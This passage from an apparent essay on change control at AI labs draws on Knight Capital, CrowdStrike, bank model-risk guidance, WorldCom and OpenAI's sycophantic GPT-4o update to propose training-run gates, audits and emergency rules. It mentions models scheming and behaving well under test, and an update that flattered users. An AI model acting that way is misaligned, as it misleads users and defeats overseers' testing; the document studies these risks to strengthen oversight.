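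The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment fell from 44% to 31%. A short and obviously correct change may need no comment, so approving without one isn't necessarily rubber-stamping. But it seems unlikely that so many more changes were obviously correct, especially as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

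The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which had enthusiastic managers and no limit on AI spending.

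For ordinary changes, the company may have made a reasonable trade, because it got far more work done and most mistakes in its kind of software are fixable. But these quality measures wouldn't reveal an insider who secretly gives themselves access to a model's weights, because that person has no reason to undo the change. A lab should therefore keep mandatory human review for changes to permissions, safeguards and the scheduler, even if automated review works well for other changes.

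AI developers show a similar pattern in the code they publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for much of it. For people who ran fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Labs may treat their private code more carefully, but the people with the most agents could also make the most changes alone.

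Human reviewers now often rely on AI as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers who answered a survey question on using AI for review had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. This can help a reviewer with unfamiliar code, but if two reviewers rely on the same AI explanation, their combined miss rate will rise from 9% towards 24%.

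He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine. Otherwise, changes may go unreviewed just because reviewers ran out of time.

### Checking the approvers

A board that has approved every request for two years deserves a closer look, but a rejection rate makes a poor target. If the lab expected its board to reject 10% of requests, members could meet the quota by rejecting forms with a missing date. The lab would learn more by also counting the requests that approvers sent back, limited or changed. A board that never rejects a run but often lowers the run's compute limit is probably doing its job.

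Records of how long an approver had a document open help to find the worst cases of approval without review. An approver who opened a 30-page record for 40 seconds didn't read it in that time, though they may have discussed it with the team the day before. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the approver may have left the document open while doing something else. DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval, but this mostly shows how busy the approvers are, since a request can wait nine days and then get one minute of attention.

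Written reasons make approvers think about the decision and give auditors something to examine later, so "looks good" isn't enough. Approvers could record which evidence they checked, the strongest argument against the change, and what would have led them to refuse. Two or three sentences would do for most high-risk changes. But an AI model can write a convincing answer in seconds, so the lab could also pick a few decisions each quarter and ask the approvers to explain them in person, without notes. Someone who read the record properly should still remember the main worry a month later.

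Planting test requests is the most direct way to measure whether approvers catch bad changes. Someone outside the board writes a realistic request with a serious fault, such as a dataset of hacking exercises under a harmless name, and submits it with the real ones. A board that normally catches 70% of bad requests has a 0.3^4 chance, or less than 1%, of missing four in a row. A board that misses all four is therefore almost certainly catching fewer than 70%, provided that the planted faults are no harder to find than real ones. Four tests a year would add only about 6% to the 64 items on the invented lab's agenda.

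The scheduler must refuse to run a planted test request even if everyone approves it. Whoever writes the request should register it with the lab's auditors beforehand, because an insider whose real request gets caught might otherwise claim it was a test. If approvers fail a test, the lab should look at their workload before blaming them. If they had four minutes to find the fault, shortening their list of requests may help more than a warning.

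## Testing by people who did not build the change

Even a careful approver depends on the test results in the change record. If the person who made the change also ran the tests, the results may repeat that person's mistakes, so companies give at least part of the testing to someone else. The IT Governance Institute made installing and testing software one of its twelve control objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley and linked it to all four kinds of ITGCs.

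### How a company tests its accounting software

The subscription company's tester works in a copy of the live system, called a test environment, where mistakes can't reach customers or the accounts. The copy should match the live system closely, because a program can work with one price table and fail with another.

Test data also has to stay out of the live system. In October 2011 the trading firm Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

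Before running the program, the tester writes down the expected results, including those for awkward cases such as a customer who cancels halfway through the year. A tester who looked at the output first might see $1,200 of revenue for one month, remember that the customer paid $1,200, and accept the figure. The tester can also run November's real contracts through the old and new versions of the program. The ticket was only about invoice layout, so the two revenue totals should match to the cent.

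The finance manager then decides whether the results are right for the business, a step called user acceptance. The SEC counts it among the basics of managing technology risk. A tester can confirm that the program matches the ticket, but the finance manager is more likely to notice if the request itself was wrong.

Finally, someone checks that the company releases the version that passed testing. Software can do this by comparing the fingerprints of the tested files with those of the files installed on every machine that runs the program.

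### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, the software that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on them for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August.

Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, so that server kept the old code. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation, and no second technician did.

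Power Peg no longer worked properly either. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

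The new code worked on every server that had it, so more testing of the code would not have helped. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss. A second technician might have missed it too. A program that compares the fingerprints on all eight servers and blocks any server that doesn't match would be more reliable and take seconds.

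Knight made the problem worse while trying to fix it. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and Power Peg started running on those too. A company should therefore test its plan for undoing a change as well as the change itself.

A lab could make the same mistake. Suppose it releases a more capable model with a stricter safety classifier on eight equal groups of servers, but one group keeps the old classifier. The tests all ran on a correct copy, so the change record shows no problem, but one request in eight goes through the weaker filter. Knight saw its losses within minutes, whereas the lab might not notice for weeks. The lab should compare the fingerprints of the weights, system prompt and classifier on every server, and send no requests to a server that doesn't match.

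### Why a model is harder to test

The revenue program has one right answer for each contract and gives the same answer every time it runs. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and most questions have many acceptable answers, so a tester can only measure how often the model's answers are bad.

Testers can also infer less from a passed test of an AI model than from one of financial software. A revenue program that handles 100 ordinary annual contracts correctly will almost certainly handle the 101st, because it applies the same written rule, but a model that refuses 100 requests for help with a cyberattack may agree to the 101st because it is worded differently. The tester can still decide beforehand which tests to run, how many times to run each, and what score should block the change.

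Timing is a bigger problem, because a training run creates the model and there is nothing to test when the lab decides whether to start. A developer can finish an ordinary program and have it tested before anyone uses it. If the lab waits until the run ends to test the model, a dangerous model will already exist, and somebody could steal it. The lab therefore has to approve the run in stages, using the evidence available at each one.

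### Four gates for a training run

The proposed sequence below is for the 43-day run in the model record.

| Gate | Evidence due | Who checks it | If the evidence is bad or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A trial run with the same code and data at 1% of the compute, samples of the data, two separate forecasts of the model's capabilities, and a test of the pause control | A researcher from another project and the safety team | The scheduler doesn't start the run |
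| At 25%, 50% and 75% of the compute | Test scores for a saved copy beside the forecasts, all changes to the code, data or settings, and any monitoring alerts | The safety team | The scheduler pauses the run |
| Before internal use | Tests for dangerous skills with the tools that staff will use, tests for hidden goals, and proof that monitoring works | The safety team, in a sealed test system | The weights stay in the test system |
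| Before release | Tests of the exact version with its system prompt and classifiers, problems found in internal use, written opinions from people who tried the model, and a tested way to withdraw it | The safety team and outside testers | The release tool refuses the model |

The evidence is weakest before launch, because it is mostly forecasts and a small trial that may not predict what the full run will do. The approvers could therefore approve the whole run but have the scheduler release a quarter of the compute at a time.

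Stopping the run at every checkpoint would cost nearly $1 million for each day of delay. The lab could instead let the run continue for up to three days while the safety team tests the saved copy, and pause it automatically if no result has arrived by then. Three days would use about 7% of the run's compute, which is a reasonable risk if the last results matched the forecasts. If they were well above the forecasts, the lab should pause the run until the tests are done.

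Tests at these checkpoints can also underestimate the model's abilities, because a half-trained model hasn't yet had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. The testers could give the saved copy a short version of that training first.

The gate before internal use is the easiest to leave out, because no customer is waiting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced models will first exist inside the labs, which may never release some of them. A lab that tested only before release might never fully test its strongest model. The paper recommends testing a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want, before staff use the model. It also proposes giving selected staff and government agencies a system card at this stage, and having two internal bodies oversee the decision.

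A model that schemes has a reason to behave well in a test. Even if the model isn't scheming, a short test can miss a lot, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview did. The lab should therefore treat the first weeks of internal use as further testing, with a few users and limited permissions.

The lab should set the scores that block internal use and release before the training run starts. By the end of the run, it will have spent about $41 million on chips, and few people will want to hear that it can't use the model.

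### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o when its tests disagreed. GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

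The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI had this evidence:

- Its automated tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
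- It gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

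The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used to train the model. A model that learns to please users will probably do well on those ratings even if it gives bad advice.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since expert testers presumably have vague worries about many good updates too. A lab could let testers delay a launch for a few days while someone turns such a worry into a test. In this case, someone could have shown the model 200 terrible business plans and counted how many it praised.

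OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' opinions and the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy to the release process, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the failure well, but OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether to block a launch. That matters because blocking one would often mean overruling good test results because of testers' impressions.

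OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The update might also have been missed under the class table proposed earlier. It would probably have counted as ordinary, because the users were the same and the model's capabilities were within the usual range. Weakening a safeguard makes a change high-risk, but someone would first have had to recognise that the main reward signal was acting as a safeguard.

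### Effective challenge at banks

Banks have long used models whose individual outputs can't be checked against a right answer. If a credit model gives a borrower a 3% chance of default, the bank can't tell from that loan alone whether the forecast was right. But if the model gives 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance each, about 300 should default. If 420 do, the model is probably wrong, or something such as a recession has affected many borrowers at once. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is called back-testing. A lab can back-test its estimates for common faults, but it can't wait for catastrophes to happen to test its estimate of their risk.

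US bank supervisors set out how banks should check such models in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Their main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on three things:

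- Incentives: validators, the people who check the model, generally shouldn't be responsible for developing or using it, or have a stake in whether it passes.
- Competence: they need the technical skill to find its faults.
- Influence: they need explicit authority to challenge the developers and take their findings to more senior people.

If validators found significant faults, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone fixed them. By this standard, OpenAI's expert testers were competent enough to notice a problem but lacked the influence to delay the launch.

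The 2011 guidance, which many articles on AI governance still cite as SR 11-7, is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, including the need for expertise, influence and enough independence to stay objective. But it puts the rigour of a review above the bank's organisational structure, and its section on validation no longer advises that validators should have no stake in the result. A bank can also use a model before validation if the need is urgent, provided it considers the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them, and decides on suitable controls, such as limited use or closer monitoring.

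The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies excluded AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of both.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). In it, the OCC suggests more independent validation for uses with more serious consequences, and notes that a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. But the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

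This guidance applies to an AI lab only if the lab is also a bank. A lab writing its own rules would do better to copy the 2011 text, because it gives more specific advice on who should validate a model.

### Who is independent enough at a lab

A developer's teammates share the same deadline, so the lab also needs testers from outside the team. The lab's safety team is more independent of the developer, but at a listed lab its members may own shares that could lose value if a launch is delayed or goes badly. Outside testers have less at stake in any one launch, but they may depend on the lab for access and future work, and they often have less time to learn how to get the most out of a model.

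The lab can divide the testing so that these weaknesses matter less. The 2011 guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. At a lab, the developers could run the routine tests. The safety team would repeat a sample of them and set the scores that block a launch. For high-risk releases, outside testers would choose some tests of their own.

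The safety team should also keep a set of tests that the developers never see. Otherwise the developers may, perhaps without meaning to, adjust the model until it does well on the known tests and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. Banks similarly set aside data that they don't use to build a model.

The safety team's pay shouldn't depend on launch dates. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validation work, and judging their influence by cases in which a bank changed a model because of them. A lab could keep a list of the launches that its testers delayed, limited or stopped. An empty list after two years would mean either that the models were unusually good or that the company wasn't listening to its testers.

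### When the result is a probability

Suppose the safety team gives a saved copy of the model 200 hacking tasks and it completes 24, or 12%. The run has to pause at 15%. With only 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so the true rate could be above the limit. The 2011 bank guidance recommended reporting a range instead of a single figure where possible, to avoid false precision. The lab could pause the run whenever the top of the range reaches 15%. If that caused too many false alarms, the lab could use more tasks. With about 550, a score of 12% would put the whole range just below 15%.

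Detecting rare behaviour takes far more tests. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. The lab would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, the dangerous behaviour would occur about 100 times a day. For faults this rare, limiting the model's permissions may protect the lab better than another round of tests.

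A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't show whether a test measures the right thing. With ten times as many users, OpenAI's A/B test would have measured more precisely how much people liked a sycophantic model, but it still wouldn't have measured the sycophancy.

Repeating a test can also let an unsafe model pass by luck. If the model has a 20% chance of passing each attempt, a team that tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. The testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and record every result, including those from earlier versions of the model, so that an approver who sees a pass can also see any failures that came before it.

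## Handling emergency changes

Approval and testing can take days, and some faults do too much damage in that time. Companies therefore let staff make emergency changes quickly and do much of the review afterwards. This exception also appeals to anyone who wants to avoid review, from a manager with a late project to a dishonest insider, so companies have to control who can use it and what they can do with it.

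### Double charges on a Friday night

Suppose the subscription company's billing system starts charging every customer twice at 9 p.m. on a Friday. A sound emergency procedure would go roughly as follows, with illustrative time limits:

1. The engineer on duty declares an emergency and opens a ticket with the time, the harm and the reason the fix can't wait until Monday.
2. The engineer phones the on-call approver, a manager who doesn't write the company's code. A rota ensures that this person or a deputy always answers.
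3. The approver agrees to one specific fix. The access system lets a named developer into the live system for four hours and copies everything the developer does to a log that the developer can't edit.
4. The developer saves the current version, makes the smallest change that stops the double charges, and tries it on a few accounts first.
5. After four hours the access ends automatically.
6. Within two working days the developer completes the change record, and a tester who didn't write the fix tests it properly.
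7. Within ten working days someone outside the team compares the log with the ticket. They check that the emergency was real and that the developer did only what the approver agreed to. If the fix fails this review, the company replaces it.

The on-call approver can't examine much in a ten-minute phone call and has to rely on the developer's account. The call mainly ensures that a second person knows about the change while it is happening. Most of the checking happens in the last two steps.

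Auditors and regulators expect most of this. GAO (2026) warns that emergency changes often involve tools that grant much broader access than staff normally need, so it wants strict control of that access and a prompt review of its use. Soon afterwards, the change should go through the same review, testing and approval as a scheduled one. The European Union requires financial firms to assess and approve emergency changes after making them. This includes temporary workarounds, which can easily become permanent. Firms must also promptly withdraw access that nobody needs any more, and avoid shared accounts as far as possible. If five engineers share an emergency password, reviewers can't tell from the log which of them made a change.

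Real procedures can be looser. The *Standard Operating Procedures for Configuration Management* (2024) of the US Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center covers the department's financial systems. An emergency change skips the review boards and goes straight to one named official, the deputy director, usually with the aim of fixing the problem within 48 hours. The requester must then make sure the checks and documents are complete, and the change goes on the control board's next agenda "for informational purposes". Having one named approver makes clear who is accountable, but the requester is also responsible for the change's record, and the board doesn't have to decide whether the change was a good one.

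### How the exception becomes the usual route

Vague criteria are often the first problem. The USDA National Finance Center lists five signs of an emergency. Four are fairly concrete, such as a fault that affects many users or has no workaround. The fifth is that the users' organisations say they can't wait. The signs are joined by "and/or", so on a literal reading the fifth is enough by itself, and most people who want a change will say they can't wait for it.

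Poor planning also creates emergencies. The department releases routine changes to its main accounting system every three months, so a team that misses the February release would normally wait until May. Under the procedure, however, a change that just misses a release can go live separately about a week later. This is sensible, because a late team with no honest way to go faster will be tempted to call its work an emergency.

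Once an emergency fix works, nobody is in a hurry to review it. The developer has moved on, and the reviewer has other work with deadlines. Two months later, other changes may depend on the fix, so rejecting it would be difficult, and the late review becomes a formality.

Emergency access that nobody withdraws is worse, because it lets people skip even the phone call. If a company grants emergency access 480 times a year and forgets to withdraw it 2% of the time, nearly ten grants a year become permanent. After a few years, many developers might be able to change the live system whenever they liked. An automatic time limit is more reliable than a reminder to withdraw access.

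Some people make changes without opening a ticket. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Information Technology Change Management Controls* (2018) found that the state's IT agency had good policies and that the changes the auditors tested followed them. But most of the agency's systems had no tools to detect changes that bypassed the process. In 2015 the state's email was down for 23 hours after a service provider made an unauthorised change. The Florida Auditor General found in 2026 that the controls over Florida's accounting system needed improvement, partly to ensure that program changes didn't bypass the change process. A low count of emergency tickets is therefore reassuring only if the company also compares its live systems with the approved versions.

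### Signs of misuse

The IT Governance Institute suggested that auditors sample emergency changes and check that each has the necessary approval and good documentation, and that the extra access ended after a set period. Auditors should also confirm that staff prepare a way to undo emergency changes, and that someone independent reviews the log of all emergency activity. A company could also look for wider patterns, although most can have innocent explanations.

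| Sign | What it may mean | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies cluster just after a missed release | Teams are using the route for late work | The release itself caused faults |
| One team declares most of them | That team avoids review | It runs the oldest system |
| The ticket has no matching alert or complaint | There was no emergency | Someone found the fault before it did harm |
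| The approval is later than the change | Someone asked for approval only after acting | The approver agreed by phone and recorded it later |
| The same fix appears every month | Nobody has repaired the underlying fault | The repair is under way but takes time |
| Temporary access is still active | The developer can make further changes alone | The emergency isn't over |

A company with old technology will probably have more real emergencies. *Implementing Technology Change* (Fintech and Digital Assets, 2021) reports that the FCA's review of UK financial firms linked older systems to a greater need for emergency changes and a greater chance that those changes would fail.

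In the same review, 1.5% of emergency changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones, according to Pinsent Masons. The FCA thought the rate for emergency changes might be lower because firms are more alert to risk during an emergency. Another possible reason is that many emergency fixes are small, such as restoring yesterday's settings. The figure doesn't show that prior review is unnecessary, particularly since HSF Kramer reports that people at the FCA's workshops named emergency changes as a source of incidents and stressed the need for expert review.

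Figures on how often companies use the emergency route are scarcer. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of State's Information Technology Configuration Control Board* (2017) sampled 78 change requests, of which only 2 were expedited or emergency requests. One of the two lacked the required approval of its priority status, but two requests are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

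Under the department's rules for technical review, an urgent request couldn't proceed until seven specialist reviewers had finished. A routine request went ahead by default if a reviewer missed the deadline. At least one reviewer missed it in 42 of the 54 requests that completed the technical review. On paper, then, urgent requests got the firmer review. Urgency can justify reviewing a request first, but it doesn't require counting a missed deadline as approval.

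### CrowdStrike's fast channel

A company can also build a permanent fast route for a whole type of change. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for attacks. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways of updating that software. Full releases went through long testing, including Microsoft's certification programme. "Rapid Response Content", which the software uses to recognise new attacks, went out much faster. CrowdStrike treated this content as configuration data rather than code.

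On 19 July 2024 a Rapid Response update crashed customers' Windows computers. The fault had been in place since February:

1. CrowdStrike released a new detection feature whose definition listed 21 inputs. The code supplied only 20.
2. In every test, and in the first updates that used the feature, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, which accepts anything. The software therefore never had to read the missing input.
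3. One of the July updates specified a particular value for the 21st input.
4. An automatic checker examined the update, but it also assumed that there would be 21 inputs, and passed it.
5. Customers' computers tried to read the 21st input and read past the end of the list. The software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's July update was a routine change sent through a channel that existed because some updates are urgent. The company also hadn't been releasing this content in stages, so it couldn't catch the fault on a small first group of computers before the rest received the update. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online.

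Several earlier updates had gone well, but none of them had used the faulty part. Past successes are the usual argument for pre-approving a type of change, so before a lab pre-approves one, it should check whether those successes covered the cases most likely to fail.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the software check the length of the list before reading it. It began testing every new update of this kind and releasing it to progressively larger groups of computers, with a wait between groups. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates. The wait leaves customers in the last group exposed to a new attack for longer. An hour's delay still seems worthwhile for most updates, since a faulty one can do more damage than many attacks.

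An AI lab might have a similar channel for classifier rules, so that within minutes it can block a new method of getting dangerous answers. The channel should accept only rules that make the classifier stricter. Before each update, software could run 10,000 past requests through the old and new rules, and reject the update if the new rules allow anything the old rules blocked. This test can miss wordings that aren't among the 10,000, but it would catch someone using the channel to switch a filter off. The lab should also apply each update to 1% of traffic for a few minutes first, because a rule that blocks every request would pass the test.

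### Emergency or commercial haste

A lab should define emergencies by whether harm grows while people wait. The main emergencies would be a failed safeguard, a model doing something dangerous, and a security breach. The person declaring the emergency should be able to say what will get worse in the next few hours and how the proposed change will reduce the harm.

A rival's launch, a promised date or a set of idle chips doesn't meet that test. Waiting may cost the lab a lot of money, and staff may feel as much pressure as during a breach, but the change they want usually adds risk instead of reducing it. The lab can still offer them an expedited route, which moves their request to the front of the queue but requires the same approvers, tests and evidence. The State Department kept expedited requests separate from emergencies, which it defined as unforeseen events affecting its systems or networks.

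Outages are harder to classify. If a software fault stops a model from answering customers, the immediate harm may be mostly lost revenue, but some customers could depend on the model for important work. The lab can reasonably repair the fault under the emergency procedure, as long as the repair does not change the model, its safeguards or who can use it.

### A one-way rule

A lab can further limit misuse by allowing emergency powers only for stopping a model or a training run, restricting it, or rolling it back to an earlier version. Anyone on duty may take these steps. Widening access, removing a safeguard or starting a large run always requires the normal approval process, however urgent the request seems. In the model record, the same rule already covers pausing and restarting a training run, because a pause is easy to reverse.

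Some urgent repairs neither restrict a model nor widen access to it, so a workable version needs a middle row.

| Urgent change | Who can authorise it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or restrict a model or run, or roll back to a version that the safety team still accepts | Anyone on duty | Review the next working day. Reversing the change needs the normal approvers. |
| Repair a fault without changing the model's abilities, safeguards or users | The on-call approver, who can't be the person making the repair | Full record in two working days, outside review in ten |
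| Widen access, weaken a safeguard or start a large run | The normal approvers, on call if necessary | Nothing to catch up on, because nobody skipped a step |

The first row requires an accepted version because a rollback can remove a safeguard. Suppose Monday's release closed a gap that let users get help with cyberattacks. On Thursday the service slows down, and an engineer restores the previous version, which reopens the gap. An insider could do the same on purpose. The safety team should keep a list of accepted versions and remove old ones as it finds problems with them. The release tool should refuse any version that isn't on the list.

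The rule must also apply only to models and runs. Otherwise someone could stop the monitoring system or restrict an auditor's access to the logs and claim to be acting cautiously.

### Objections to the one-way rule

The most serious objection is that stopping or rolling back a system can itself cause harm. When Knight Capital's trading system malfunctioned in 2012, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the old fault to those servers too. Shutting down a lab's model might likewise harm a hospital that relies on it to sort urgent messages, or the lab's own security team if it relies on one to detect intruders.

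These examples are a reason to prepare for stops. The lab can test each rollback before release, as part of the change record, and roll back one group of servers before the others. If Knight had rolled back in stages, staff might have seen a second server start to malfunction while the other six were still working. The lab could also ask customers with critical uses to keep a backup, and give on-duty staff milder options than a full stop, such as blocking one tool or one type of request. Even so, staff will sometimes stop something they should have left running.

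Another objection to the one-way rule is that some real emergencies require more access or weaker safeguards. A new classifier might start blocking every medical question at 3 a.m., and loosening it would remove a safeguard, so two approvers would have to agree. Doctors who use the model would lose a little over half an hour if the two normal approvers are on call and answer within half an hour. If the approvers are asleep until 9 a.m., doctors would lose six hours, and staff will look for a way around the rule. During a breach, the security team might want to use the lab's strongest hacking model, without its usual refusals, to find out how the intruder got in. The lab could write and test a plan for this in advance, limit it to named people and sealed machines, and still require two approvers to activate it. The one-way rule is practical only if the lab pays for a reliable on-call rota.

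A third worry is that one angry employee, or an attacker with a stolen password, could shut down the whole service. The lab could let the stop take effect immediately but alert a second person, who would have an hour to confirm it or ask the normal approvers to reverse it. False alarms are affordable for training runs. Pausing the 43-day run in the model record wastes $40,000 an hour, so ten false alarms of three hours each would cost $1.2 million, or about 3% of the run's spending on chips.

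### The invented lab's 480 emergencies

The hypothetical lab makes 480 emergency changes a year, or 8% of its 6,000 production changes. If 5% of those weren't emergencies, 24 changes a year skipped prior review when they should have had it.

The 24 false emergencies could easily include several of the worst requests of the year, even though they are few compared with the thousands of standard changes that go ahead without individual review. People have the most reason to disguise a change that would fail a proper review. If the 24 were only as risky as the lab's other changes, about 1% would be high-risk, or one every four years.

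An auditor who samples 25 of the 480 changes has about a 73% chance of picking at least one of the false emergencies, which is enough to reveal a habit of declaring them. But the auditor has only about a 5% chance of picking one particular change, such as the one in which an insider gave themselves access to a model's weights.

The lab has time to review them all. At 20 minutes each, 480 reviews take 160 hours a year, or about four weeks of one person's time. Some will need longer, but many will be simple stops and rollbacks that take five minutes to check. The reviewer should record whether each emergency was real and, if it wasn't, why the change was treated as one. If 15 of the 24 false emergencies came from one product team in the weeks before its launches, the lab should look at how that team sets its launch dates.

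## Restraining the people who run the company

A false emergency at least leaves a ticket for someone else to review, but a chief executive may not need a ticket. When senior managers set aside controls that bind everyone else, auditors call it management override. It is hard to prevent because executives appoint the approvers, set their pay, can dismiss them, and can often rewrite the procedure.

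### WorldCom's top-level entries

In 2001 WorldCom was spending about half its revenue on carrying calls and data, but kept reporting about 42%. Its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, hid the difference by having staff record some of these costs as investments. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers joined WorldCom's board after the fraud came to light, to investigate it. Their *Report of Investigation* (2003) describes how simple the method was.

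WorldCom did have a control. Investment spending normally needed an Authorization for Expenditure, which managers used to approve and track it. Sullivan's entries had none, because staff typed them straight into the general ledger, the company's central accounting record, after each quarter had ended. The third quarter of 2001 went roughly like this:

1. Before auditors tested the account that held the earlier false entries, staff moved the money elsewhere. They turned $544 million into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each.
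2. The controller, David Myers, gave the manager who reported investment spending a Post-it note telling him to "assume $742 million".
3. The general accounting group moved $742,725,000 from costs to investments.
4. Other departments adjusted their own records by hand so that the totals agreed.

Over five quarters, WorldCom recorded $3.5 billion of costs as investments this way. Without these entries, it would have reported a loss in three of those quarters.

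A second person was involved every time, but that person was following orders. One accounting manager moved $771 million based on a one-page list. It didn't worry her, because she often made entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support.

Some staff did object. By the fourth quarter, nobody in the property accounting group was comfortable making the entry, so the group sent a draft to general accounting, where someone else entered it. A manager in another group refused to spread the amount across the company's lines of business, and his boss did it himself. Refusing only passed the work to someone else, because nobody took the problem outside the chain of command. Many employees told the investigators they knew of nobody independent they could tell. Human resources received only two complaints about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither, and both employees soon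 left.

Myers could also restrict the people who were supposed to check him. When he learned in July 2001 that internal auditors were reviewing the cost of carrying calls, he had the accounting system's security administrator block their access to the area that showed top-level adjustments. The internal auditors reported mostly to Sullivan, and the board's audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year.

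The internal auditors first heard of the entries on 29 May 2002, a month after the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned. Sullivan asked them to postpone their audit, but they carried on. Once an auditor got into the system that recorded the entries, he quickly found the first one because it was a huge round number. WorldCom announced the false accounting on 25 June. A lab's auditors should therefore have permanent access to every record in the scheduler, and no executive should be able to withdraw it.

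### How often the top is involved

WorldCom was unusually large, but the involvement of its top officers was typical. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study sponsored by COSO, examined 347 alleged accounting frauds that the SEC pursued between 1998 and 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%, so it named both in about 48%.

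These are shares of the frauds that the SEC pursued, so they don't measure how likely an executive is to commit fraud. The SEC may also be more likely to pursue senior people, and those it names have not necessarily been convicted. Within two years of the SEC finishing its investigation, prosecutors had indicted about 20% of the chief executives and finance chiefs, and courts had convicted just over 10%. But even if the true share of frauds involving top executives were half as large, controls that stopped only junior staff would miss many of them.

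An AI lab has no comparable count of unauthorised training runs. Its executives may have less reason to hide a run, since they can often get one approved openly. They would most need secrecy for something others at the lab would refuse to approve.

### The Act's answers, tried on a lab

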